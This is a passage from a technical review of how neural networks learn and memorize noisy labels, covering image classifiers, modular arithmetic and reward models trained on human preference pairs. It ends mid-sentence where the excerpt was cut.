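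The MNIST result also seems to conflict with the separation that Kubo and colleagues measured, in which mislabeled images moved away from clean images of the same class. They attribute the difference to network size, since the MNIST network was much smaller than theirs. The word "isolation" is therefore used both for mislabeled images that stay surrounded by their true class and for those that move away from it.

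Gamba and colleagues found large regions of wrong predictions around mislabeled images in wide networks, which counts against the idea that each memorized wrong label is a narrow exception. They also measured how steeply the loss on the training images changes when the pixels change slightly. In networks wide enough to fit all the labels, this steepness fell, rose and fell again over 4,000 epochs, along with test error. They measured it over the whole training set, so the result doesn't show whether the second fall happens around clean images, mislabeled ones or both.

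In their comparison of fully trained networks, when test error fell for the second time as width increased, predictions improved around clean images but not around mislabeled ones. Smoothness can't be the whole cause, because it also increased with width in networks that Gamba and colleagues trained on entirely wrong labels, and those networks still performed close to chance on new images.

This explanation also fits poorly with which test images improve. If a network gradually confined the damage from its wrong labels, it should mostly recover the test images it forgot during the dip in accuracy. Instead, the networks of Stern and colleagues mostly began to classify other images correctly. Confinement may still account for part of the recovery, but this pattern is better evidence for late learning.

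### A last layer out of step with the features

The recovery could also come from the last layer, which turns a network's features into class scores. In Chou and colleagues' account, this layer learns at a different speed from the earlier layers that produce the features, and test accuracy falls when one gets ahead of the other.

Chou and colleagues report that a newly fitted linear classifier beats the network's own last layer, which explains the dip in test accuracy better than the recovery. During the dip, the features of images in the same class became less similar to each other, relative to the features of images from different classes. During the recovery, the features matched the noisy labels more closely than the true ones. Chou and colleagues infer that wrong labels dominate the changes to the last layer during the recovery, but this doesn't explain why test accuracy rises at the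 same time.

Stephenson and Lee's last-layer experiment helps explain why test error falls again, and it removed the mid-training hump at every noise rate they tried. At many epochs of an ordinary ResNet18 run, they held the features fixed and calculated the weights the last layer would reach if it trained on them forever. There is no exact formula for these weights under the usual loss, so they used an approximation that works much like a least-squares fit to the given labels, including the wrong ones.

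The network with the new last layer also had lower test error than the ordinary network whenever the labels contained noise, and about the same error when they did not. So even when the ordinary network's test error peaked, its features held enough information for a better classifier. Stephenson and Lee add that the ordinary network approaches the lower error very slowly during its second fall. At least in ResNet18, then, much of the second fall seems to come from the last layer learning to make better use of features that were already there.

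They interpret the calculation as skipping to the end of training, where the order of learning no longer matters. Another possibility is that the calculated weights are less sensitive to noise. The last layer of a standard ResNet18 receives 512 features, and a least-squares fit of so few features to 50,000 labels averages out many random errors. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* did the opposite and removed the hump by slowing the last layer. Both changes work, which suggests that the mismatch in speed matters more than whether the last layer is fast or slow.

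The neighbor results for ResNet18 suggest how the mismatch might end. When memorization begins, the last layer may have to bend its class boundaries around frogs labeled as trucks, because their features still resemble those of other frogs. As training continues, the earlier layers may place those frogs among the trucks, so the last layer can return to simpler boundaries that also suit new images. This would explain how features can match the noisy labels more closely while test accuracy rises. It is a conjecture, because the neighbor results compare fully trained networks of different widths, not successive epochs.

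### An experiment to separate the explanations

Late learning and a slow last layer are compatible explanations. The linear model is a model of a last layer, because its weights act on fixed features. The two explanations differ only if the network still has to build the features for difficult clean images when test error peaks. A weak form of isolation, in which each wrong label does less harm over time, is compatible with both. The strong form, in which every wrong label becomes a narrow exception, conflicts with the measurements of Gamba and colleagues and with the ResNet18 neighbor results.

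One could separate them by saving a network at the top of the hump and continuing from there in several ways:

- Train only the last layer and freeze the rest. If test error falls as far as in an ordinary run, the features were already sufficient.
- Train all the layers, but first remove the clean images that the network has not yet fitted. If the second fall shrinks, those images were driving it. A control run should remove equally many clean images that the network has already fitted.
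- Train all the layers, but remove the mislabeled images. If test error drops quickly and the forgotten test images come back, the wrong labels were still doing harm that the network could undo.

If test error falls a second time because the network isolates its wrong labels, removing the clean images it hasn't yet fitted should not prevent the fall, since the network can isolate wrong labels without them. If the fall comes from learning those images late, removing them should prevent it. If the fall depends on those images and also appears when only the last layer is trained, the last layer is learning late from difficult clean examples, as in the linear model. The experiment would be most informative on both ResNet18 and the six-layer network of Kubo and colleagues, since nearly all the evidence about the last layer comes from ResNet18.

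## Settings where wrong labels are learned as early as correct ones

Networks usually fit clean examples first because these examples share features and pull the weights in the same direction. Wrong labels can be learned as early as correct ones if the correct labels have little in common early in training, as in some arithmetic tasks, or if the wrong labels have a lot in common, as they may when people make the errors.

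### Wrong sums in modular addition

In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu trained small networks on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The training set contained half of the 12,769 possible problems. Each network had a single hidden layer, with 17 to 4,097 units, and had to pick one of 113 answers for each problem. Liu and Lu assigned random incorrect answers to up to 80% of the training problems and trained for 200,000 epochs, using the whole training set at every step.

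The fraction of mislabeled problems that the model had memorized rose before its accuracy on the clean problems did. This happened with Adam, its variant AdamW, a newer optimizer called Muon, and plain gradient descent, which learned far more slowly. Memorization was modestly faster than learning the clean problems, and the difference was larger at lower noise rates.

Liu and Lu explain the reversed order through the gradient. Write **g**₁ for the summed gradients of the clean problems and **g**₂ for those of the mislabeled ones. A small step against the total gradient lowers the average loss of each group at a speed proportional to

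clean problems: **g**₁ · (**g**₁ + **g**₂) / number of clean problems

mislabeled problems: **g**₂ · (**g**₁ + **g**₂) / number of mislabeled problems

At the start of training, the two sums partly opposed each other, but both speeds were positive. Liu and Lu argue that each mislabeled problem can get a larger push because the mislabeled group is smaller.

The mislabeled group's small size can't be the whole reason, because **g**₂ also has fewer terms. If the gradients of different problems were unrelated, the two groups would be learned at about the same speed at any noise rate. Mislabeled problems can be learned faster only if they reinforce one another more, per problem, than clean ones do.

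The addition table suggests why wrong answers might be learned as early as correct ones. Clean problems that share their first number, such as 7 + 0, 7 + 1 and 7 + 2, always have different answers, while random wrong answers to these problems sometimes match. Until the network learns to combine the two numbers, the correct answers may be slightly harder to fit than random ones. This would also explain why the gap is larger at low noise rates, where more of the problems that share a first number are clean.

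The network quickly reaches 100% training accuracy but learns to add much later, when test accuracy rises, a delay known as *grokking*. So when it learns the wrong answers faster than the correct ones, it is mostly memorizing both. Models do not always learn arithmetic in this order. The language model in *Reason to Rote* gave correct sums for mislabeled problems before it memorized the wrong answers.

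### The MNIST check

Liu and Lu also trained a three-layer network on MNIST to see whether the effect is specific to arithmetic. They again used the whole training set at every step, so each epoch is one weight update. The last column of the table shows the chance level, which is (1 − *A*)/9 for a network that predicts the true digit for a fraction *A* of the images.

| Noise rate | Epoch | Accuracy on clean images | Memorized fraction | Chance level |
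|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.8% |

In the first epoch, the memorized fraction is almost exactly what chance would produce, so there is no sign that the network had learned any wrong labels. Liu and Lu read this epoch as an early lead for the wrong labels, but the lead appears only because the network did worse than guessing on the true ones. The evidence for a reversed order therefore comes from modular arithmetic, where chance matters much less because there are 113 possible answers.

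A drop like the one in the second epoch also occurs on photographs. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* reports that on CIFAR-10, the memorized fraction fell and then rose to 100% at several noise rates. We would expect a fall while a network learns the true classes, because fewer of its predictions match the wrong labels by chance.

Even in arithmetic, the reversal may depend on full-batch training. Liu and Lu expect it to weaken or disappear with small batches, because a step that helps the model fit the wrong labels in one batch generally doesn't help it fit those in the next.

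### A correct rule behind wrong answers

The networks trained on 80% wrong answers did badly on new problems, but their weights contained the correct rule. Liu and Lu extracted it by treating each hidden unit's weights as a sum of waves. Waves suit this task because they repeat, as a clock does, and adding two numbers corresponds to adding the phases (starting positions) of two waves. Theorists have worked out an exact solution for a similar network that squares its hidden signals. In that solution, each unit uses a single frequency, and the phase for the answer is the sum of the phases for the two numbers.

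Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each unit, and the filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy. The deleted part, run as a separate network, still reproduced many of the wrong answers but did poorly on new problems.

The filter may supply part of the rule, since its design relies on knowing the exact solution and it improved test accuracy even for networks trained on clean data. But it only selects frequencies, and the network also needs the right phases to add correctly. The network learned those phases in training, and they came close to the relation in the exact solution.

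Deleting whole units helped much less than deleting frequencies, so the rule and the memorized answers seem to be spread over the same units. Liu and Lu also filtered a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its last layer reduced the memorized fraction from 100% to 36.8% and raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%.

A network with high test error may therefore have learned the correct pattern even though its outputs don't reflect it, as in the ResNet18 of Chou and colleagues, whose last layer made poor use of its features. But the frequency filter works only because we know the form of the rule in advance, and nobody has a comparable formula for recognizing dogs.

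### Errors made by people

Human labeling errors are rarely random. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats them as structured and predictable, and notes that researchers often assume random label flips because the real causes of the errors are poorly understood.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid crowd workers to relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers for each image. They then generated artificial noise with the same rates of confusion between classes. For example, if the workers had labeled a tenth of the deer "horse", the researchers gave that label to a random tenth of the deer. The two kinds of noise therefore differ only in which images are mislabeled.

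The workers' errors were concentrated in certain kinds of image. When Wei and colleagues divided each class into five groups of similar images, the pattern of errors differed between groups far more than chance would allow. A ResNet-34 also memorized the human errors more easily than the artificial ones, and its accuracy on clean test images was lower:

| Labels used for training | Noise rate | Test accuracy, human errors | Test accuracy, artificial errors |
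|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker per image | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

These gaps don't show that the network learned the human errors during the early-learning phase. Early-learning regularization, which holds a network to its early predictions, was 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points more accurate with human errors than with artificial ones. It should have done worse if human errors had dominated the early predictions. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* also found that the true class came first in its run with human errors. On CIFAR-10, human errors seem easier to memorize than random ones, but the network still learns most of them after the clean examples.

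About 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels that Wei and colleagues collected are wrong. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, one wrong label was more common than the correct one. A network that starts with the most common label would learn the wrong one for these classes. Some labels counted as wrong are still accurate, though. For example, some photographs show a man holding a flatfish, and the label "man" counts as wrong because the official label is "flatfish".

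### Which errors a network learns early

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, found that the mislabeled images learned first do the most harm. They used CIFAR-10 with 40% artificial label noise that depended on each image's content, and recorded when a network first predicted each wrong label two epochs in a row. They split the 20,000 mislabeled images into five groups of 4,000, from earliest learned to latest, and added each group separately to the 30,000 clean images.

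New networks did worst when trained with the group of wrong labels that was learned earliest, although the noise rate was about 12% each time. A network already trained on the clean images also learned this group fastest, so these wrong labels are easy to learn even after a network has learned the true classes.

Many of these images resemble the class they are mislabeled as. One, labeled "ship", shows an airplane against a wide sea. In a run with 20% noise, Yuan and colleagues compared each mislabeled image's features with the average features of its true class and of its wrong class. Among the errors learned early, 53.8% were closer to the wrong class, compared with 5.4% of the others. Early stopping would prevent the model from learning most of the 20,000 errors in such a dataset, but the model would still learn many of the most harmful ones.

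Methods that treat easily fitted examples as clean can fail when wrong labels are also easy to fit. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degraded images with blur, fog and other effects, and had a panel of classifiers relabel them. Two popular methods for noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on these labels in ways they did not when the errors came from unreliable labelers at similar noise rates. But on the crowd workers' CIFAR-10 labels, DivideMix was about as accurate as with artificial noise, so errors that depend on the example are not always hard to handle.

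### Wrong labels from image search

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, questioned whether networks learn patterns first when the errors come from the web. In Mini-ImageNet (100 classes) and Stanford Cars (196 car models), they replaced up to 80% of the images with wrong results from image searches, such as a fly that came up for "ladybug". For comparison, they gave the same share of the original images random wrong labels. The table shows peak and final accuracy on clean images at 60% noise. "Pretrained" networks had already trained on ImageNet.

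| Dataset and network | Random errors: peak | End | Web errors: peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | 80.5% | 40.9% | 78.6% | 70.3% |
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 44.6% | 26.0% | 57.6% | 49.0% |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained | 47.5% | 32.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 9.1% | 6.8% | 66.2% | 66.2% |

With web errors, accuracy fell much less after its peak, and on Stanford Cars it hardly fell at all. Jiang and colleagues take a large drop as a sign that the network learned a good pattern before it memorized the noise. They conclude that networks trained with web errors may not learn patterns first, at least when the classes are as similar as car models.

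The drop may also be small because memorizing web errors does less harm. Many of the web images belong to none of the classes. Learning to call flies ladybugs causes no mistakes on a test set without flies, whether the network learns this early or late. The web images also replaced clean ones, so no original photograph of a ladybug had a wrong label. To establish the order of learning, one would have to track the memorized fraction during training.

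Under either explanation, early stopping helps less with label errors from the web than with random ones. For pretrained networks on Stanford Cars, stopping at the best point would have raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points with web errors, compared with 14.7 with random errors.

### A subgroup with mostly wrong labels

*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an annotator who labels every poodle "cat". Wrong labels can be learned as early as correct ones even when the error is less consistent. Suppose a training set has 10,000 dogs, including 1,000 poodles, and annotators label 600 of the poodles "cat". Then 60% of the poodles are mislabeled, although only 6% of all the dogs are.

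The network first learns the features that all dogs share, and because 94% of dogs are correctly labeled, it gives poodles a 94% probability of "dog" too. By the residual argument, each of the 600 mislabeled poodles then pulls toward "cat" with a strength of 0.94, and each of the 400 correctly labeled ones pulls back with 0.06. The features that poodles share therefore receive a net pull toward "cat" of 600 × 0.94 − 400 × 0.06 = 540, while a feature found in only one mislabeled photograph receives a pull of 0.94.

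The network therefore learns to classify poodles as cats soon after it learns what dogs look like, and long before it memorizes individual photographs. The 400 correctly labeled poodles become exceptions it has to memorize one at a time. If the same 600 errors were scattered at random over all the dogs, only about 60 poodles would be labeled "cat". The network would keep classifying poodles as dogs and learn the errors late.

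Drory and colleagues tested a more extreme case on MNIST. They divided the images of each digit into groups by similarity and gave every image in one group the same wrong label. With 20% of all labels wrong, test accuracy was about 80%, compared with nearly 100% when the errors were scattered. Accuracy fell even though they used early stopping throughout. Their networks tended to predict the most common label among similar training images, which was wrong for every test image that resembled a mislabeled group.

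Early stopping can even favor the wrong rule. If the same annotators label the held-out data, they will also label 60% of the held-out poodles "cat". When the network switches from "dog" to "cat", its measured error on poodles falls from 60% to 40%, while its true error rises from zero to 100%. Further training might then help. A network that fits every label may classify a new image by copying the label of a similar training image, as the final MNIST accuracies reported by Baygorrea and Gomes suggest. If so, it would get about 40% of new poodles right.

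The memorized fraction is also misleading here, because it counts all 600 wrong labels as memorized although the network has learned a single rule. Baygorrea and Gomes tested only class-dependent noise, and they warn that with other noise, their measure of memorization may include learnable patterns.

The overall noise rate is a poor predictor of such errors. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, 2022) shows that even a little noise can reduce accuracy if it is concentrated where the boundary between two classes can move. Human preference data may be vulnerable in this way, since Pan, Yang and colleagues (*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, 2026) expect annotators to disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts.

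Networks learn clean examples first when the correct labels form the easier pattern, but they don't always form it, even when most labels are correct. In modular addition, the correct answers follow a perfect rule, but the network learns it too late to fit the correct examples before the mislabeled ones. A network can also learn wrong labels early when they are concentrated in a smaller group it can recognize. If annotators label only 40% of poodles as cats, but nearly all of those with clipped fur, the network can still learn early to label clipped poodles as cats.

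## Reward models and repeated passes over noisy human preferences

Chatbot developers depend heavily on labels that record human judgment. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and chooses the better one, and this recorded choice is called a preference pair. A reward model learns from many such pairs to score responses, and developers train the chatbot to write responses with high scores. Errors in the labels can therefore reach the chatbot through the reward model. These labels also differ from labels on photographs because two careful annotators can choose different responses without either making a mistake.

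### The Bradley-Terry loss

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score *r*. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, converts the scores of two responses to the same prompt into the probability that a person prefers the first:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

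Only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 0 means a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's choice:

loss = −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that training a reward model on preference pairs amounts to training a two-class classifier with a logistic regression loss. The difference between the two responses' scores replaces the weighted sum in an ordinary logistic regression, and a wrong label is a pair in which the chosen and rejected responses are swapped.

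The residual argument for dog photographs therefore also applies to preference pairs. If annotators usually prefer the more detailed response, the reward model learns that pattern early and later fits the exceptions one by one.

The loss on a pair never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it by widening the gap between the two scores. Afsharrad and colleagues tested an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on RewardBench, a standard collection of pairs for evaluating reward models. It ranked 433 pairs incorrectly, and in the worst cases it scored the wrong response about 20 points higher, which corresponds to odds of almost 500 million to one in favor of that response.

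### Mistakes and disagreement

Suppose that 70% of people would prefer response A to response B, and the dataset contains one annotator's choice. A model that predicts 70% for A has an average log loss of 0.61 when new annotators judge the same pair:

−(0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3) = 0.61

When 70% of annotators prefer A, predicting 70% gives the lowest average loss on new annotators' choices. If the model has instead memorized the recorded choice and gives it a probability of 99%, its average loss on those choices is 1.39 when the recorded choice is A and 3.23 when it is B. The recorded choice is A with a probability of 70%, so the overall average is 1.94. A model with no information about the pair that predicted 50% would have a loss of only 0.69.

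Memorization hurts accuracy less than it hurts the loss. The model that predicts 70% for A matches the choices of 70% of new annotators, and the one that memorized a single choice matches 58% on average (0.7² + 0.3²).

An annotator who prefers B has not made an error that more care would have prevented, although 30% of the records for such pairs would count as mislabeled if the majority's choice were defined as the true label. That definition also hides part of the harm from memorization. Memorizing a record that agrees with the majority still more than doubles the loss, from 0.61 to 1.39, because the model becomes overconfident about a question on which people differ. Memorizing a correct label for a photograph of a dog does not cause this harm.

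### Estimates for public datasets

Agreement between annotators is the most direct evidence of how often preference labels are wrong or disputed. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites earlier findings that annotators comparing responses to general instructions agreed with each other 73% of the time, and that people agreed with the collected preferences between summaries 76% of the time.

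An agreement rate of 73% can occur when far fewer than 27% of the labels are wrong. If annotators judged independently and opinion were split the same way on every pair, the split would be about 84 to 16, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73, and about 16% of labels would go against the majority. The agreement rate would also be 73% if annotators were unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly divided on the other 54%. In that case no label would be a mistake, but any single label on a divided pair would be arbitrary. Distinguishing these cases requires several people to label each pair.

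For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, quote a noise rate of 25% to 30% from earlier work, without an account of how anyone measured it. Pan and colleagues, in their work on reward models, used an automatic method. They ran Cleanlab, software that flags labels in conflict with a classifier's predictions, on five datasets:

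| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The range is too wide to be explained by annotator care alone. Pan and colleagues model each sample as one prompt and one response with a score, not as a pair. A good response that lost to an even better one may then count as bad, and a classifier that sees it alone has no information about the comparison. In a dataset with two equally common labels, random guessing would disagree with about half of them, which is close to the figure for SHP. The two highest figures may therefore reflect the difficulty of judging a response in isolation more than wrong labels.

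### What changes after the first pass

During the first pass, a reward model scores each pair before training on it, so it can lower the loss only by learning things that also apply to pairs it has not seen. The training loss is therefore a fair estimate of the loss on new pairs. From the second pass on, the model can also lower the training loss by recalling particular pairs, so that loss can fall below the loss on new pairs.

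Memorization starts during the first pass, however. Each step adjusts the weights to make a recorded choice more likely, partly by using details found only in that pair. The adjustments based on those details remain in the weights, but they don't improve predictions until the pair comes up again.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models for three passes over preference pairs and found that the training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass. The weights hardly change between the last batch of one pass and the first batch of the next, so general improvement cannot explain the sudden drop, and the model must have remembered something about the pairs.

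That is much faster than in the MNIST runs, where the network needed about ten passes to memorize a tenth of the wrong labels. A reward model starts from a language model that already represents text in great detail, which probably makes it easier to distinguish one pair from the others.

The first pass's protection against overfitting also depends on the pairs not sharing responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes this problem in OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because it trained on the same responses repeatedly. OpenAI then put all the pairs from one prompt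 into the same batch, so that each response contributed to only one update.

Limiting training to a single pass does not keep a reward model from learning systematic errors, such as annotators' habit of choosing the longer response, because the model can learn these errors as early as it learns the correct labels.

### Results from second and later passes

OpenAI trained its InstructGPT reward model for one pass over the data, because more passes clearly worsened the loss on held-out pairs. Held-out loss also rose after the first pass in the supervised stage, in which the language model learns to imitate responses written by people. But OpenAI continued that stage for 16 passes, because the model's responses kept getting better scores from the reward model and better ratings from people.

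The two decisions are compatible. In the supervised stage, the loss measures how much probability the model gives to one writer's exact words, and a model can write better responses while that probability falls. A reward model's scores, by contrast, are used directly to train the chatbot, so any overconfidence in them affects that training. Still, OpenAI's evidence about the reward model concerns its loss, not its accuracy.

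Companies were still avoiding second passes in 2025. The technical report on Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a language model for businesses, attributes a "catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch" to heavy memorization by reward models. It gives no figures for the collapse, so we can't tell whether accuracy fell or only the loss rose.

Cohere responded by training in two stages on different data. The first stage was one pass over about 4 million lower-quality pairs, which an ensemble of reward models had relabeled. The second used about 350,000 high-quality pairs, with smaller batches and a peak learning rate less than a tenth as high.

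Cohere also used *soft labels*, which are probabilities instead of definite choices. Some came from the strength of an annotator's preference. The highest-quality pairs got a label of 0.999, and reliable ties got 0.5. For a soft label *q*, the loss is lowest when the score difference is log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), which is 0 for a tie, 0.85 for a label of 0.7, and 6.9 for a label of 0.999. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the score difference grows in the labeled direction. Soft labels therefore limit how much confidence a model can gain by memorizing a pair, but they don't prevent it from memorizing the pair.

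Verhoeven and colleagues report accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, after fine-tuning it on two datasets of conversations in which users chose among several responses to their own prompts. PRISM contains 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users, and the part of Community Alignment that they used contains 137,000 pairs from 770 users. For each dataset, they trained 25 models on different subsets, each time holding out all the pairs from some users.

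| Dataset | Accuracy after one pass | After three passes |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 65% | 63% |
| Community Alignment | 72% | 69% |

Both held-out loss and held-out accuracy were best after one pass. Verhoeven and colleagues continued to three passes only to study memorization. The drop of two or three points is real but modest. It may understate the damage in ordinary use, because they trained only a small set of added weights, about 2% of the total. Several studies they cite found that models trained this way memorized less than models trained in full.

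### No sign of a second fall

The published results don't show the error falling a second time in any of these experiments. Verhoeven and colleagues extended five of their runs to ten passes, the longest training in any of the experiments, and found that longer training made the validation results substantially worse.

Reward models memorize much faster than the ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, where a hump could last 200 epochs, so the number of passes is a poor basis for comparing the two. In the ten-pass reward-model runs, the training loss kept dropping at the start of each pass, and Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the model had memorized all the pairs. If so, these runs had reached the stage at which test error starts to fall again in some image networks.

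Test error might still fall a second time later in training, or only in larger models, but that fall would not necessarily be worth waiting for. In Stephenson and Lee's runs, the first minimum was already lower than the second at a noise rate of 10%, and the agreement rates suggest that at least 16% of preference labels go against the majority or settle a tie arbitrarily. The comparison is loose because it applies a threshold from small photographs to text. Someone could test it by training a small reward model for a few hundred passes and measuring its accuracy on pairs that many people have judged.

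### One comparison that outweighs a thousand

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) explain the harm from long training with a bandit problem, which involves choosing among options, or "arms", of unknown value. Arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, so arm 1 beats either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset compares arm 1 with arm 2 a thousand times, but with arm 3 only once.

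The thousand comparisons are enough to estimate the gap between arms 1 and 2 accurately, but the single comparison has a 27% chance of going to arm 3. If it does, the training loss keeps falling as arm 3's score rises without limit above arm 1's. A system trained to maximize these scores will choose arm 3, which is worth nothing. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-armed problem in which complete training has at least a 9% chance of making the test loss arbitrarily large.

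Very short training avoids this. If all scores start out equal, then after one step of gradient descent on the whole dataset, each arm's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Arm 1 wins about 731 of its comparisons with arm 2 and loses 269. Even if it also loses to arm 3, its wins minus losses come to about 461, compared with 1 for arm 3 and −462 for arm 2, so arm 1 is correctly ranked far ahead. Zhu and colleagues see this as one reason why one or two passes work well in practice. The step uses each comparison once, as a single pass does, although a neural network takes many smaller steps during a pass.

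The rare comparison plays the same part here as the collar in a single dog photograph.

### Updating the labels along with the model

Zhu and colleagues designed *iterative data smoothing* to make longer training safe. After each pass, the method replaces the label *y* of every pair with a mixture of the old label and the model's current prediction *p*:

*y* ← (1 − β)*y* + β*p*

The experiments with language models used β = 0.7. Suppose that after the first pass, the model gives a recorded choice a probability of 40%. The label for that choice changes from 1 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. If the prediction stays at 40%, another pass lowers the label to 0.45. The gap between the label and the prediction has then shrunk from 0.6 to 0.05, so the pair has little further effect on the model.

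The method resembles early-learning regularization, but it changes the labels instead of adding a term to the loss. The weight of the original label falls to 30% after one pass, 9% after two and 3% after three.

Zhu and colleagues analyze how quickly the method updates the scores relative to the labels. When annotators have compared two responses many times, the scores approach their true values before the labels have changed much. When a pair has rarely been compared, its label moves toward 0.5 before the scores have changed much. The updates have to be stopped at some point, because if both continue forever, they can settle only where every response has the same score. A second version of the method avoids this flaw in theory, but it overfitted and did worse in preliminary experiments.

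To test the method on text, they trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on HH-RLHF. They replaced the human labels with choices simulated by a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. Test loss began to rise after one or two passes with the ordinary loss, but with iterative data smoothing it fell until it leveled off. When they then trained chatbots against the learned scores, the true reward declined after a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model and kept rising with the smoothed one.

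The simulated labels make the result cleaner but also easier to achieve. Every wrong label in this experiment is a chance draw from a known probability, which is the kind of noise the method assumes. Real annotators have consistent biases, and if a reward model learns one in the first pass, its predictions will carry it into the new labels and weaken the correct labels that contradict it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias, as well as chance, may contribute to overfitting. They also found it helpful to return to the best saved model at the end of each pass, which protects the labels from a bad update. On a second dataset, of summaries, test accuracy with the ordinary loss did not drop much, though the chatbots trained against the two reward models still differed significantly.

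### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Other experiments make reward models look robust. Shen and colleagues took four public datasets, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs, and trained four language models on the result. They write that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are flipped. Their own figures at 30% are less favorable. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of what the same model achieved without flipped labels:

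| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million weights | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

These percentages make the models look better than they are, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model had 70% accuracy with the original labels, keeping 95% of that would leave it at 66.5%, a loss of 3.5 of the 20 points by which it beat guessing. Keeping 78.9% would leave it at about 55%, a loss of about three quarters of those 20 points.

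Even so, most of the models still ranked responses fairly well. Random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. If 70% of people prefer A and 30% of the labels are then flipped, A wins in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the records. A model that learns this probability still ranks A first, but with a score difference of 0.32 instead of 0.85. Shen and colleagues likewise found that predicted probabilities moved toward 50% as they flipped more labels. This happened sooner on HH-RLHF and LMSYS than on the other datasets, which may mean that the labels in those two datasets were noisier to begin with.

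Afsharrad and colleagues found even greater tolerance, using labels that record how strongly an annotator prefers a response on a seven-level scale from −3 to 3. They replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with one that learns the boundaries between the levels. When they replaced 25% of the labels at random, the reward model did as well as with the original labels, and it still learned something useful at 50%. Shifting labels by one level hardly changed performance, even when they shifted every label.

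Part of this tolerance comes from the seven-level scale. If a replacement label is equally likely to be any of the seven levels, it reverses a preference only three times out of seven, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses about 11% of them. Shifting a label by one level can turn a weak preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

These results are consistent with the harm from a second pass, because a reward model can tolerate many flipped labels if training ends while it is still learning what the pairs have in common. Afsharrad and colleagues trained their main models for eight passes but kept the version with the best accuracy on held-out pairs. In a separate five-pass comparison without added noise, their model predicted the exact level of preference for 60% of the training pairs but only 30% of the test pairs, so memorization was well under way by the end. The experiments show that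 a noisy run produces a good reward model at some point, which may not be the end of the run.

### A guarantee for a limited number of steps

Im and Li give a mathematical version of this tolerance for *direct preference optimization*, which trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The method implicitly scores each response as β log(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the chatbot assigns to the response, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training began, and β is a constant. The loss is the same function of the score difference as in the Bradley-Terry model.

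Their theorem assumes that the model represents prompts as points on a sphere in *d* dimensions. The points form two clusters, and people prefer one response in the first cluster and the opposite response in the second. Each label is flipped at random with probability ε. For a limited number of steps, and with *N* examples, the error on new examples is at most about

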